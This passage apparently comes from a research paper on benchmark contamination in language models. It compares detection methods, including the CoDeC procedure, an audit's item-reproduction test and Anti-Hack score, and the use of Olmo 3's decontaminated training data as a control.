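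Golchin and colleagues found that demonstrations led GPT-4 to reproduce more memorised text, which seems to conflict with this. Their demonstrations also showed how to complete an item, so learning the task may explain part of the increase. CoDeC has no completion task. The difference may also depend on the model, which could be checked by running both tests on the same one.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 audit of base models, used a more direct test on 20 benchmarks, checking whether models could reproduce the items. Its Anti-Hack score gives a lower bound on accuracy by counting every reproduced item as wrong. But the test can miss contamination if a model has memorized only the answers or learned a reworded copy of the items.

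A builder can also leave out the reproduced items and compute the retrieval gain and the inflation on the remaining items. If inflation is much larger there, contamination had lowered the figure for the full benchmark. Too few items may remain for this to work, as would happen with the model that reproduced nearly all of HumanEval.

A better option is to run the procedure on a model whose developers filtered its training data against the benchmark. For part of its training, *Olmo 3* (2025) removed text that matched any split of its benchmarks, including the training splits. This suits few-shot tests because the demonstration pool is usually the training split. A model that has memorised the pool might recall a close match even after the builder has deleted it from the prompt.
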